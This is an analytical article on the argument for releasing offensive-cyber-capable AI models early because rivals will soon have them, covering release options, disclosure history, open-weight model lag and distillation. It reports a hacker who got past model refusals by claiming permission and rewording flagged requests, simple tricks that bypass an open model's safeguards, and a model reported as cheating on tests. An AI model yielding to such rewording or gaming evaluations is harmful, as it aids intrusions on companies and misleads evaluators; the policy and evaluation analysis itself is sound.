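# The "race to deploy" argument: releasing an AI capability early because others will have it anyway

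## The argument and where it comes from

The "race to deploy" argument is a case for releasing a dangerous AI capability early. Developers who make it accept that the capability could do serious harm in the wrong hands. But they argue that others will soon have it anyway, so it is better to give it now to the people who must defend against it. Most of the dispute in 2026 has been about cyber security, because AI models have become very good at finding the software flaws that attackers use to break into computers.

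Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, made the argument in April 2026. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws better than nearly any human expert. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give the model to selected defenders but not release it generally, because "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In an August 2026 post, *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, the president of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, urged every organisation to start using AI for its defences immediately. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) defines the "defender's window" as a limited chance to equip defenders before strong attack capabilities spread. The accompanying blueprint describes the defenders' advantage as "potentially temporary".

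### Flaws, patches and dual use

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, read its files or take control of it. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability and a working method of abusing it an exploit. A patch is a corrected piece of code, and it protects only the computers whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who maintain the software, so no patch exists. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. The maintainers patched it after Anthropic reported it.

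Schneier (2001), in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, described how the danger from a single flaw changes over time. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw, and it rises as word spreads. It jumps when somebody builds a tool that exploits the flaw automatically, because people without skill can then attack. A patch reduces the danger but never eliminates it, because many owners don't install it. Schneier pictured this as a curve of danger against time, and saw the aim of security policy as minimizing the area under it.

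Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, because a maintainer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it do the same work until they find the flaw. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, applies the term to AI cyber capabilities in general. Writing exploits also has a peaceful use, since it shows a defender with a long list of suspected flaws which ones an attacker could really use. Even so, this skill worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the working parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one, and gave this as a main reason for holding the model back from general release.

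### The release options

Release means any step that lets people outside the developer use a model, so a developer has more choices than yes or no. The most restrictive is to withhold the model and let only its own staff use it, but this does not fully secure it. OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, lists leaks, theft and distillation (training a copy on a model's outputs) among the dangers a developer has to guard against.

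A developer can also give access only to vetted partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it again in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, which went at first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. A wider form of release is monitored hosted access, in which the model stays on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, cut a user's quota, close an account, or train the model to refuse some requests.

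A developer loses all of that control when it releases a model with open weights, meaning that it publishes the model's trained parameters. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, notes that attackers can strip out such a model's safety training and train it further for their own purposes.

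One company can use several of these options at once. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was already publicly available. Days earlier, the company had announced that it was delaying another model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

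### Five premises

Developers rarely lay the argument out in steps. Put in order, it needs five premises:

1. Other people, attackers among them, will soon have the capability.
2. Withholding it would not change that.
3. Defenders can use the capability to reduce harm.
4. They can do so before attackers catch up.
5. The developer is entitled to decide.

The conclusion is that the developer should release the capability now, at least to defenders. OpenAI stated nearly all of this argument in its April plan. It said that cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, that attackers "will not wait", that AI can tilt the balance towards defence, and that democratic societies must turn a temporary lead into lasting protection before malicious actors catch up. OpenAI did not separately argue that the developer is entitled to decide.

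Premise 1 is a forecast of counterfactual availability, meaning whether, when and to whom the capability would be available if this developer did not release it. To be useful, the forecast needs a date and a list of recipients. Brockman put open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones in cyber skill. That claim covers nearly everyone, because anybody can download open weights. A forecast that a rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service will soon catch up is much narrower. An earlier date does not simply strengthen the argument. If attackers are three months from the capability, defenders have three months to prepare. If attackers are three years away, defenders have ample time, but a release that leaks to criminals could add three years of attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

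Premise 2 is a separate claim from premise 1, because even if a capability is on its way, a release may bring it sooner, for instance by giving rivals outputs to copy. Anyone making the argument has to show that the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, is small. They also have to show that "someone else would have done it" can ever be a valid excuse, and that the forecast that others will have the capability anyway rests on something better than every developer believing it and acting on it.

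The claim that defenders can reduce harm depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. A list of newly found flaws protects nobody until someone writes the patches and the owners of the machines install them. Anthropic's security researchers, in a passage that skybrian reposted, expected defence to dominate in the long run but warned that "the transitional period will be fraught". That supports premise 3 better for the distant future than for the next few months, which the argument is about.

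Premise 4 compares two periods of time, and two similar terms can confuse the comparison. A defender-first window is the period in which selected defenders have a model before its wider release, and the developer sets its length. OpenAI's "defender's window" closes when attackers get the capability from any source, and no single developer controls that date. In either window, defenders need a head start, meaning protection already in place before attackers have the capability. A water utility that receives access in spring but doesn't install its patches until the next winter may get no head start, because attackers could have the capability by then.

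Unlike the other four premises, the last one, that a developer's own judgement is enough, could not be settled by measurement. Even if the other four are true, the developer may be the wrong party to make the choice. If the forecast is wrong, much of the harm falls on hospitals, banks and their customers, who had no part in the decision. OpenAI's October blueprint asked governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers, which is slightly at odds with this premise.

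A developer who gives up premises 1 and 2 may still have good grounds for release, because the benefits to defenders may exceed the harm. But it then has to count that harm as its own doing, and can no longer subtract most of it on the grounds that others will have the capability anyway.

### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from this reasoning and often slide from one to another.

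The most cautious version of the argument is that developers should release to defenders first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued for this, but they initially differed on how many defenders to admit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with about a dozen large organisations and about 40 more that maintain critical software. OpenAI's action plan of the same month proposed tiers of access to such models, with stricter vetting and monitoring for the more permissive ones. OpenAI objected equally to limiting access to a very small circle and to unrestricted release. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the rule as broad access that grows with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

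Saxe goes further and argues that developers should release to everyone now, because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before it ships. Saxe adds that attackers already have open-weight models and have little reason to use a hosted service where a security team is watching them. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, and have American laboratories release open weights more aggressively.

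These two conclusions depend on different premises. Release to defenders first depends on a window before attackers have an equal capability. If attackers already have one, or will have one before anyone can patch, going first gains little. General release creates no such window, because an attacker can sign up on the same day as a hospital. It needs a stronger version of premise 3, that defenders gain more than attackers even when both have the same tool. Evidence that a few months of early access helped defenders therefore doesn't support general release, and the claim that the window is closing is a poor argument for it.

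The remaining conclusion is that a company or country should build the capability in the first place. Anthropic moved towards this conclusion in its Glasswing announcement, where it called the new cyber capabilities a further reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". That claim concerns who should develop AI and how fast. A person can reject it and still support giving an existing model to defenders, or accept it and think the model should be withheld.

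### Locks, and what rogues already know

The reasoning is much older than computers. During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks that the English public had thought secure, and some people objected to discussing the methods openly. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, by Hobbs and George Dodd, answered them in 1853. It argues that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths debated it. (Dodd compiled the text, Charles Tomlinson revised it and Hobbs corrected the sheets, so the famous passage may not be in Hobbs's own words.) Honest people therefore benefit from learning that a lock is weak, because dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit the weakness. The book compares this with the adulteration of milk in London, where press reports taught buyers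 to look more carefully but told the milkmen nothing new.

The argument depends on thieves already knowing about a weakness when owners do not, which was sometimes the case. When the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in master-key systems in the early 2000s, locksmiths were furious. According to Schneier in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, both locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but customers had not. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Blaze set the 1853 passage beside a 1953 safe-opening manual that told readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it.

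The assumption is weaker for Hobbs's own feats. A note at the front of the treatise records that one of the locks, made by the firm of Bramah, took Hobbs sixteen days. According to a passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew that, "fortunately for our safes", until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". If this is right, a method can be in a standard reference work for nearly two decades without reaching most thieves. The milk comparison obscures this difference between a method being available somewhere and being known to the average burglar.

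### The full-disclosure dispute

The same dispute arose over software. At first, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately. From 1988, a clearing house called CERT passed these reports on and published the details once a fix was ready. According to Schneier, this gave vendors no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Users of Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, instead practiced what became known as full disclosure. They posted the details of flaws publicly, often with working exploits, though many warned the vendor first.

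In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, defended public disclosure of software flaws. Like Hobbs, he assumed that attackers often know about a flaw already, and may hold an exploit for months or years before the vendor hears of it. He added that whatever one person finds, someone else has probably found or will find. Rauch admitted that disclosure puts dangerous code in irresponsible hands, and that the main question, how much damage a flaw would have done if everyone had kept it secret, is difficult to answer.

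Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, thought recent events had answered the argument that attackers already knew what was being published. Five worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, had caused havoc within a year. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed out that all five exploited flaws for which step-by-step instructions were public, and that some reused the published code and even the file names. The people who copied this material had not already known how to exploit the flaws. Publication had not saved the victims either, because few users had installed the patches that vendors had issued as much as a year earlier.

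In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, disputed the most notorious case, the Code Red worm. He wrote that Code Red descended from an earlier worm whose author had exploited a flaw with no public details, and that Code Red itself used a cleverer method than the published one. He conceded that the announcement of the flaw Code Red exploited seemed to have triggered the worm's release. He also distrusted the proposed alternative, a closed group of vendors and experts who would share the details among themselves. He argued that such groups leak and that nobody had explained who would qualify to join.

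Culp and Levy can both be right, because Levy had in mind skilled attackers, who could manage without the advisories, and Culp had in mind novices, who could not. Schneier believed that full disclosure had helped far more than it hurt, but he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. Full disclosure also worked partly because publicity shamed vendors into fixing their products, which had nothing to do with what attackers knew. So the record of the 1990s supports "they have it anyway" less strongly than it may seem to.

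The AI version also makes a different claim about when attackers get the capability. Hobbs and Dodd wrote that rogues know already, and Rauch that they know already or soon will. A developer who argues that defenders have a window has to claim that most attackers do not have the capability yet. Saxe, who argues that attackers are already well equipped, is closer to the locksmiths on this point than Anthropic or OpenAI is. What is released is different too. A published lock-picking method exposed one design, and a Bugtraq post exposed one flaw, which the maker could then repair. A model that finds flaws can look for others after the first is patched.

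## Whether the capability will exist anyway, and how soon

"It will exist anyway" combines four claims: that somebody else will build the capability, when they will have it, who will then be able to use it, and what safeguards, if any, it will have. Together, these claims are a forecast of counterfactual availability. A developer can be right that a rival will build the capability but wrong about when it will arrive, who will be able to use it, and what safeguards it will have.

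OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for a later version of Mythos Preview. So a comparable capability existed outside Anthropic almost at once, but OpenAI kept the model on computers it controlled and left its safeguards on for the public. Some sceptics, whose argument the research group Epoch AI has examined, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected disaster as soon as a second company had the capability, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone had it with the safeguards off.

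### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk a standard measure in this debate. They compared the risks of open models with those of closed models and older tools such as search engines. This comparison is useful because a model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if a search engine already explains it. They also wanted analysts to describe existing defences and say how hard it would be to defend against any new risks.

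A marginal-risk figure leaves out several things that the race argument needs. It measures the harm a model adds to what people can do today, but the argument is about what they will be able to do in six months. It excludes the benefit to defenders, which has to be calculated separately. It also doesn't account for the possibility that releasing the model may make the alternatives arrive sooner. Finally, if ten laboratories in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the increases add up.

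An example with invented figures shows what difference the date makes. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 January, and a rival will publish the weights of an equally capable model on 1 July. Attackers do 10 units of harm a month with unrestricted access and 2 with monitored hosted access. Defenders prevent 5 units a month with either.

| What the developer does on 1 January | Harm added by 1 July | Harm prevented by 1 July | Balance |
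|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes open weights | 60 | 30 | 30 worse |
| Offers monitored access | 12 | 30 | 18 better |
| Offers monitored access, and this brings the rival's release forward to 1 May | 28 | 30 | 2 better |

A developer who publishes the weights is answerable for six months of earlier harm. It isn't to blame for attacks in August, which the rival's model would have made possible, but it can't take credit for August's patches either. "They would have had it anyway" cuts off the benefits on the same day as the harms. (The two histories are not quite identical after 1 July, since a patched machine stays patched and stolen medical records stay stolen.)

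In the last row, the monitored release helps the rival finish two months early. Attackers do 2 units a month through April and 10 units a month in May and June, for a total of 28. The developer did not publish the rival's weights, but those two months of unrestricted access would not have happened without its release. They offset nearly all the good that the release did.

If the rival were due on 1 April instead of 1 July, every figure in the first two rows would halve, and neither balance would change sign. A shorter wait for the rival lowers the stakes of the decision, but the decision still depends on whether release does more good than harm each month.

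The argument is stronger when attackers and defenders would wait for different lengths of time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model of release around this point. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model's weights, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, but a hospital's IT department usually can't. If attackers in the example would have found such a route by 1 March, publishing the weights adds only two months of harm, or 20 units, and still prevents 30, so the first row is now 10 better.

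Commey doesn't conclude from this that release is right, because opportunistic attackers, who act only if the capability is easy to get, have almost no other way to get it. Suppose they do half of the harm and would otherwise have waited until July. Publishing the weights then adds 10 units of harm from the sophisticated attackers and 30 from the opportunistic ones, and the balance is again 10 units worse. Anyone who argues that "attackers" will have the capability anyway therefore needs to specify which attackers they mean.

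### How a release speeds up the others

Once a laboratory knows that a rival has built a capability, it no longer risks spending a year on an impossible project. Withholding the model doesn't prevent this if the developer announces it publicly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A restricted release may even give rivals a reason to hurry. When Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, launched its GLM-5.3 model in August, it presented the model as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Shutting people out of a useful product creates a market for a substitute, though the launch doesn't prove that Anthropic's policy made Z.ai work faster.

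Published methods help rivals more directly, because they show which of many possible approaches worked. A developer can limit this by publishing results without the methods, but this makes the work harder for outside researchers to check.

Distillation works even if the developer publishes nothing. A company sends many requests to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. An ordinary customer account is enough, so every hosted release gives rivals material to copy. In June 2026, researchers at the firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might have learned this way from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond.

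In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official quoted by Reuters said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

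If the American official is right, American releases largely determine how fast Chinese models improve, so an American developer who says that China will have the capability anyway is partly predicting the effects of its own product. If distillation is a minor factor, the forecast depends less on American releases.

Distillation may also pass on hacking skill less well than other skills. The Decoder, a news site, noted that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack techniques, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few such techniques. A company that trained on those answers could catch up on standard benchmarks and still be poor at writing exploits, which would explain some of the test results below. But a company can also develop the missing skill itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise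 cyber tasks in controlled environments and that the model improved sharply at exploits. Filters on a hosted model therefore probably delay a determined rival but don't stop it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the clearest test of the claim that others will have a capability anyway, because anybody can download them and nobody can enforce their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

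AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 70 self-contained problems in areas such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and breaking into websites. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest needed a specialist with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each problem. AISI measured how far each model lagged by counting the months between its release and that of closed models with comparable success rates. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro performed like one released five months earlier.

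The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps between the attacker's first foothold and the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it has few ranges, and because a model that stalls may be bad at following a long plan rather than lacking hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably understated their abilities slightly.

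The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber skill on par with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models AISI had matched it with on the self-contained problems. CAISI rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it "significantly below" the leading closed models. The institutes used ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks are based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model earns credit as it moves from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the program, to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine.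 Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

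"Four to seven months behind" and "significantly below" can both be true. AISI's July estimate matched open models with closed ones from November 2025 and February 2026. The joint test compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when the leading models are improving faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the leading models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind can. By February, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises that ratio to about 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

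AISI warned in July that its figure did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps. Two results from the autumn suggest that they have. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber capability index and found that the best open-weight model, now GLM-5.3, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag seems to be longer in cyber than in general ability, where Epoch AI put it at an average of four months since the start of 2026. The longer lag is consistent with the idea that filters keep some hacking skill from being copied, but it could have other explanations.

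In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Moonshot released Kimi in October, four months after Mythos 5, and its weights in November, five months after. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), both models ran with the same attack tools, and AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on one range, a small company network with up-to-date antivirus on every machine, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show that Kimi is better, but they make it hard to argue that it is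 far behind. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" while the capability available to everyone had risen.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by roughly four to seven months for most of 2026. This suggests that people who can run open-weight models will have similar capabilities soon. But the December result shows a lag similar to July's, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that the gap is about to close.

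### Testing Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It said these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Such models arrived early, by Anthropic's own account. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models of similar capability "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help. As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. It also said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. But in Anthropic's simulated tests,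 simple tricks got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own forecast, especially when the news reflects badly on a competitor. Other measurements put GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. If we count Barry's six to seven months back from the model's release in August, we get January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, but it doesn't suggest that the model has mastered such attacks.

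Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because it kept up with Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview, and AISI did the testing. Kimi's weights came out in November, shortly before the forecast period began. The part of the forecast about safeguards has also held up. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Even so, the model performed that well in AISI's tests and refused none of the tasks.

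The weak point in Anthropic's forecast is the word "many". OpenAI had a comparable model before Anthropic made the forecast, and Z.ai and Moonshot have followed. Three companies are too few to count as "many", but the forecast runs until June 2027. For the race argument, though, a single open-weight release matters more than the number of companies, because it makes the capability available to everyone.

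The dates also roughly answer the question in the worked example. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. An open-weight equivalent followed in late August if GLM-5.3 counts, or in November if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it would have been responsible for about five to seven extra months of harm, plus whatever time the release saved its rivals. The forecast was good, but that is still enough time for a great deal of damage or patching.

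### Why an equal score is not a usable substitute

A benchmark score can make two models look more alike than they are. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 could therefore replace Mythos 5 for finding known flaws, but it would be noticeably weaker at producing working attacks.

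It is hard to measure how well a model finds software flaws. When Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to spot them, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, Pogorelec reports. This memory sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what the model had already found. A model used to attack a bank's private software would have no remembered original to compare it with. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem affects measurements of both open and closed models.

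Simulated networks are closer to real break-ins, but they have been easier targets than real networks. One such simulation, "The Last Ones", has a route to the goal built in on purpose, no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. That success rate may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed, but it is a serious problem for one attacking a network where somebody investigates the first failure.

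Under Commey's definition, a substitute must be adequate for the attacker's particular task, so a model that replaces Mythos Preview for finding flaws may not replace it for carrying out an intrusion on its own. The attacker also needs whatever else the task requires, such as enough computing power to run a very large model, so the weights may be freely available long before everyone can use them.

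Unequal scores can also mislead, because an adequate substitute for routine crime may arrive well before any benchmark shows parity. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers who obtained his files found that he often gave vague, unskilled instructions and let the model fill in the rest. He told the models that he had permission for the work. They flagged his requests ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren judged that he could now do the same on his own computer with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model well behind the frontier.

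A somewhat weaker substitute may also be much cheaper. AISI calculated that, on problems both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per problem and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A gang that wants to try a thousand targets may therefore prefer the weaker model.

Uren concluded that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. His evidence supports this for what he called "workaday hacking", but is weaker for finding zero-days in heavily tested software. In June, he acknowledged that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. AISI's December tests have weakened that reservation, at least for small networks, though both models still failed on the hardest range.

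### GPT-2

The best-known earlier attempt to gain time in this way was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage for several paragraphs in plausible English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam on a large scale, so when it announced the model in February 2019, it published a description of the method and only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Commey calls this staged release the standard example of using time as a policy tool.

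In August 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own version of the full-sized model. The two had recently completed master's degrees at Brown University, and they worked from OpenAI's published description, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, they defended the release with a limited version of the race argument, writing that their work was not unique and that researchers needed large models to learn how to counter machine-written text.

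The prediction that others would have the capability anyway came true in about six months. But Gokaslan and Cohen could move so quickly partly because OpenAI had published how GPT-2 worked, which is the acceleration described earlier. Their release also made OpenAI's remaining delay less useful, because for the last two and a half months OpenAI was withholding something that a determined person could download elsewhere.

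When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the original fear was unfounded, as people often argue, or that the nine-month delay worked as OpenAI had hoped. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February 2019. The case is a better guide to how soon a capability spreads than to how much harm an earlier release does. It is an imperfect guide even to the speed of spread, since far fewer people can afford to train a leading model in 2026 than could afford to spend $50,000 in 2019.

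### How often two people find the same flaw

The same question arises for each flaw a model finds. If Rauch was right that other people soon find the same flaws, a defender who reports one reveals little that others wouldn't soon discover, and a government that keeps one secret for spying leaves its citizens exposed. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. It estimated that within a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical collection. On average, a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years before someone made the flaw public. *Taking Stock: Estimating Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) examined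 more than 4,300 reported flaws in browsers, Android and a widely used encryption library. It found that 15% to 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports about popular products, where many researchers were searching the same code for rewards. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection of flaws with public disclosures. Their figure is best read as a minimum because it leaves out any flaw that another group had also found but kept secret. Even the higher estimate contradicts the strong form of Rauch's assumption, since at least four in five flaws had no recorded second discoverer within the year.

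These rates describe human searchers, and there is good reason to expect higher rates now. If another party finds a fifth of the flaws in a program, the chance that it has found any particular flaw is about one in five, and higher if both parties search in similar ways. AI models increase how much a search covers, and an open-weight model lets thousands of people search in nearly the same way. Once anyone can download a model that is good at finding flaws, it is much less safe to assume that a flaw will stay secret because it has stayed secret for years. Large programs might still contain so many flaws that even thorough searches seldom overlap. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and nobody knows how many they missed.

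Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes fixes to its code before users receive them in an update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had the AI model GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files and steal saved passwords. A flaw that nobody else would have found for years can therefore become available to attackers on the day a defender publishes the fix. This isn't independent rediscovery, because the model learns where to look from the fix.

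## Whether equal access helps attackers or defenders more

If attackers and defenders will both have a capability, the case for releasing it depends on which side gains more. This comparison is called the offence-defence balance, an idea from the study of war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the balance depends on the kind of attack and who the opponents are. For example, an AI model could help a large bank more than it helps thieves, but help a village school less than it helps the same thieves.

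People also measure the balance in different ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to how likely anyone is to attack, how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. A change can favor defenders on one measure and attackers on another. For example, faster patching might halve the damage from each attack while attacks become twice as common.

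### Whom a publication helps

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2's release, in which they saw AI researchers borrowing arguments from computer security that might not apply to AI.

How much attackers gain depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing working code extends this zone to less skilled people. Releasing a model extends it much further, because the model can apply the knowledge for them, as Opus 4.5 did for the young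 man in Addis Ababa.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not count one version of "they would get it anyway", the claim that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That rule would exclude the most common form of premise 1, though a developer could still argue that attackers would build the capability themselves.

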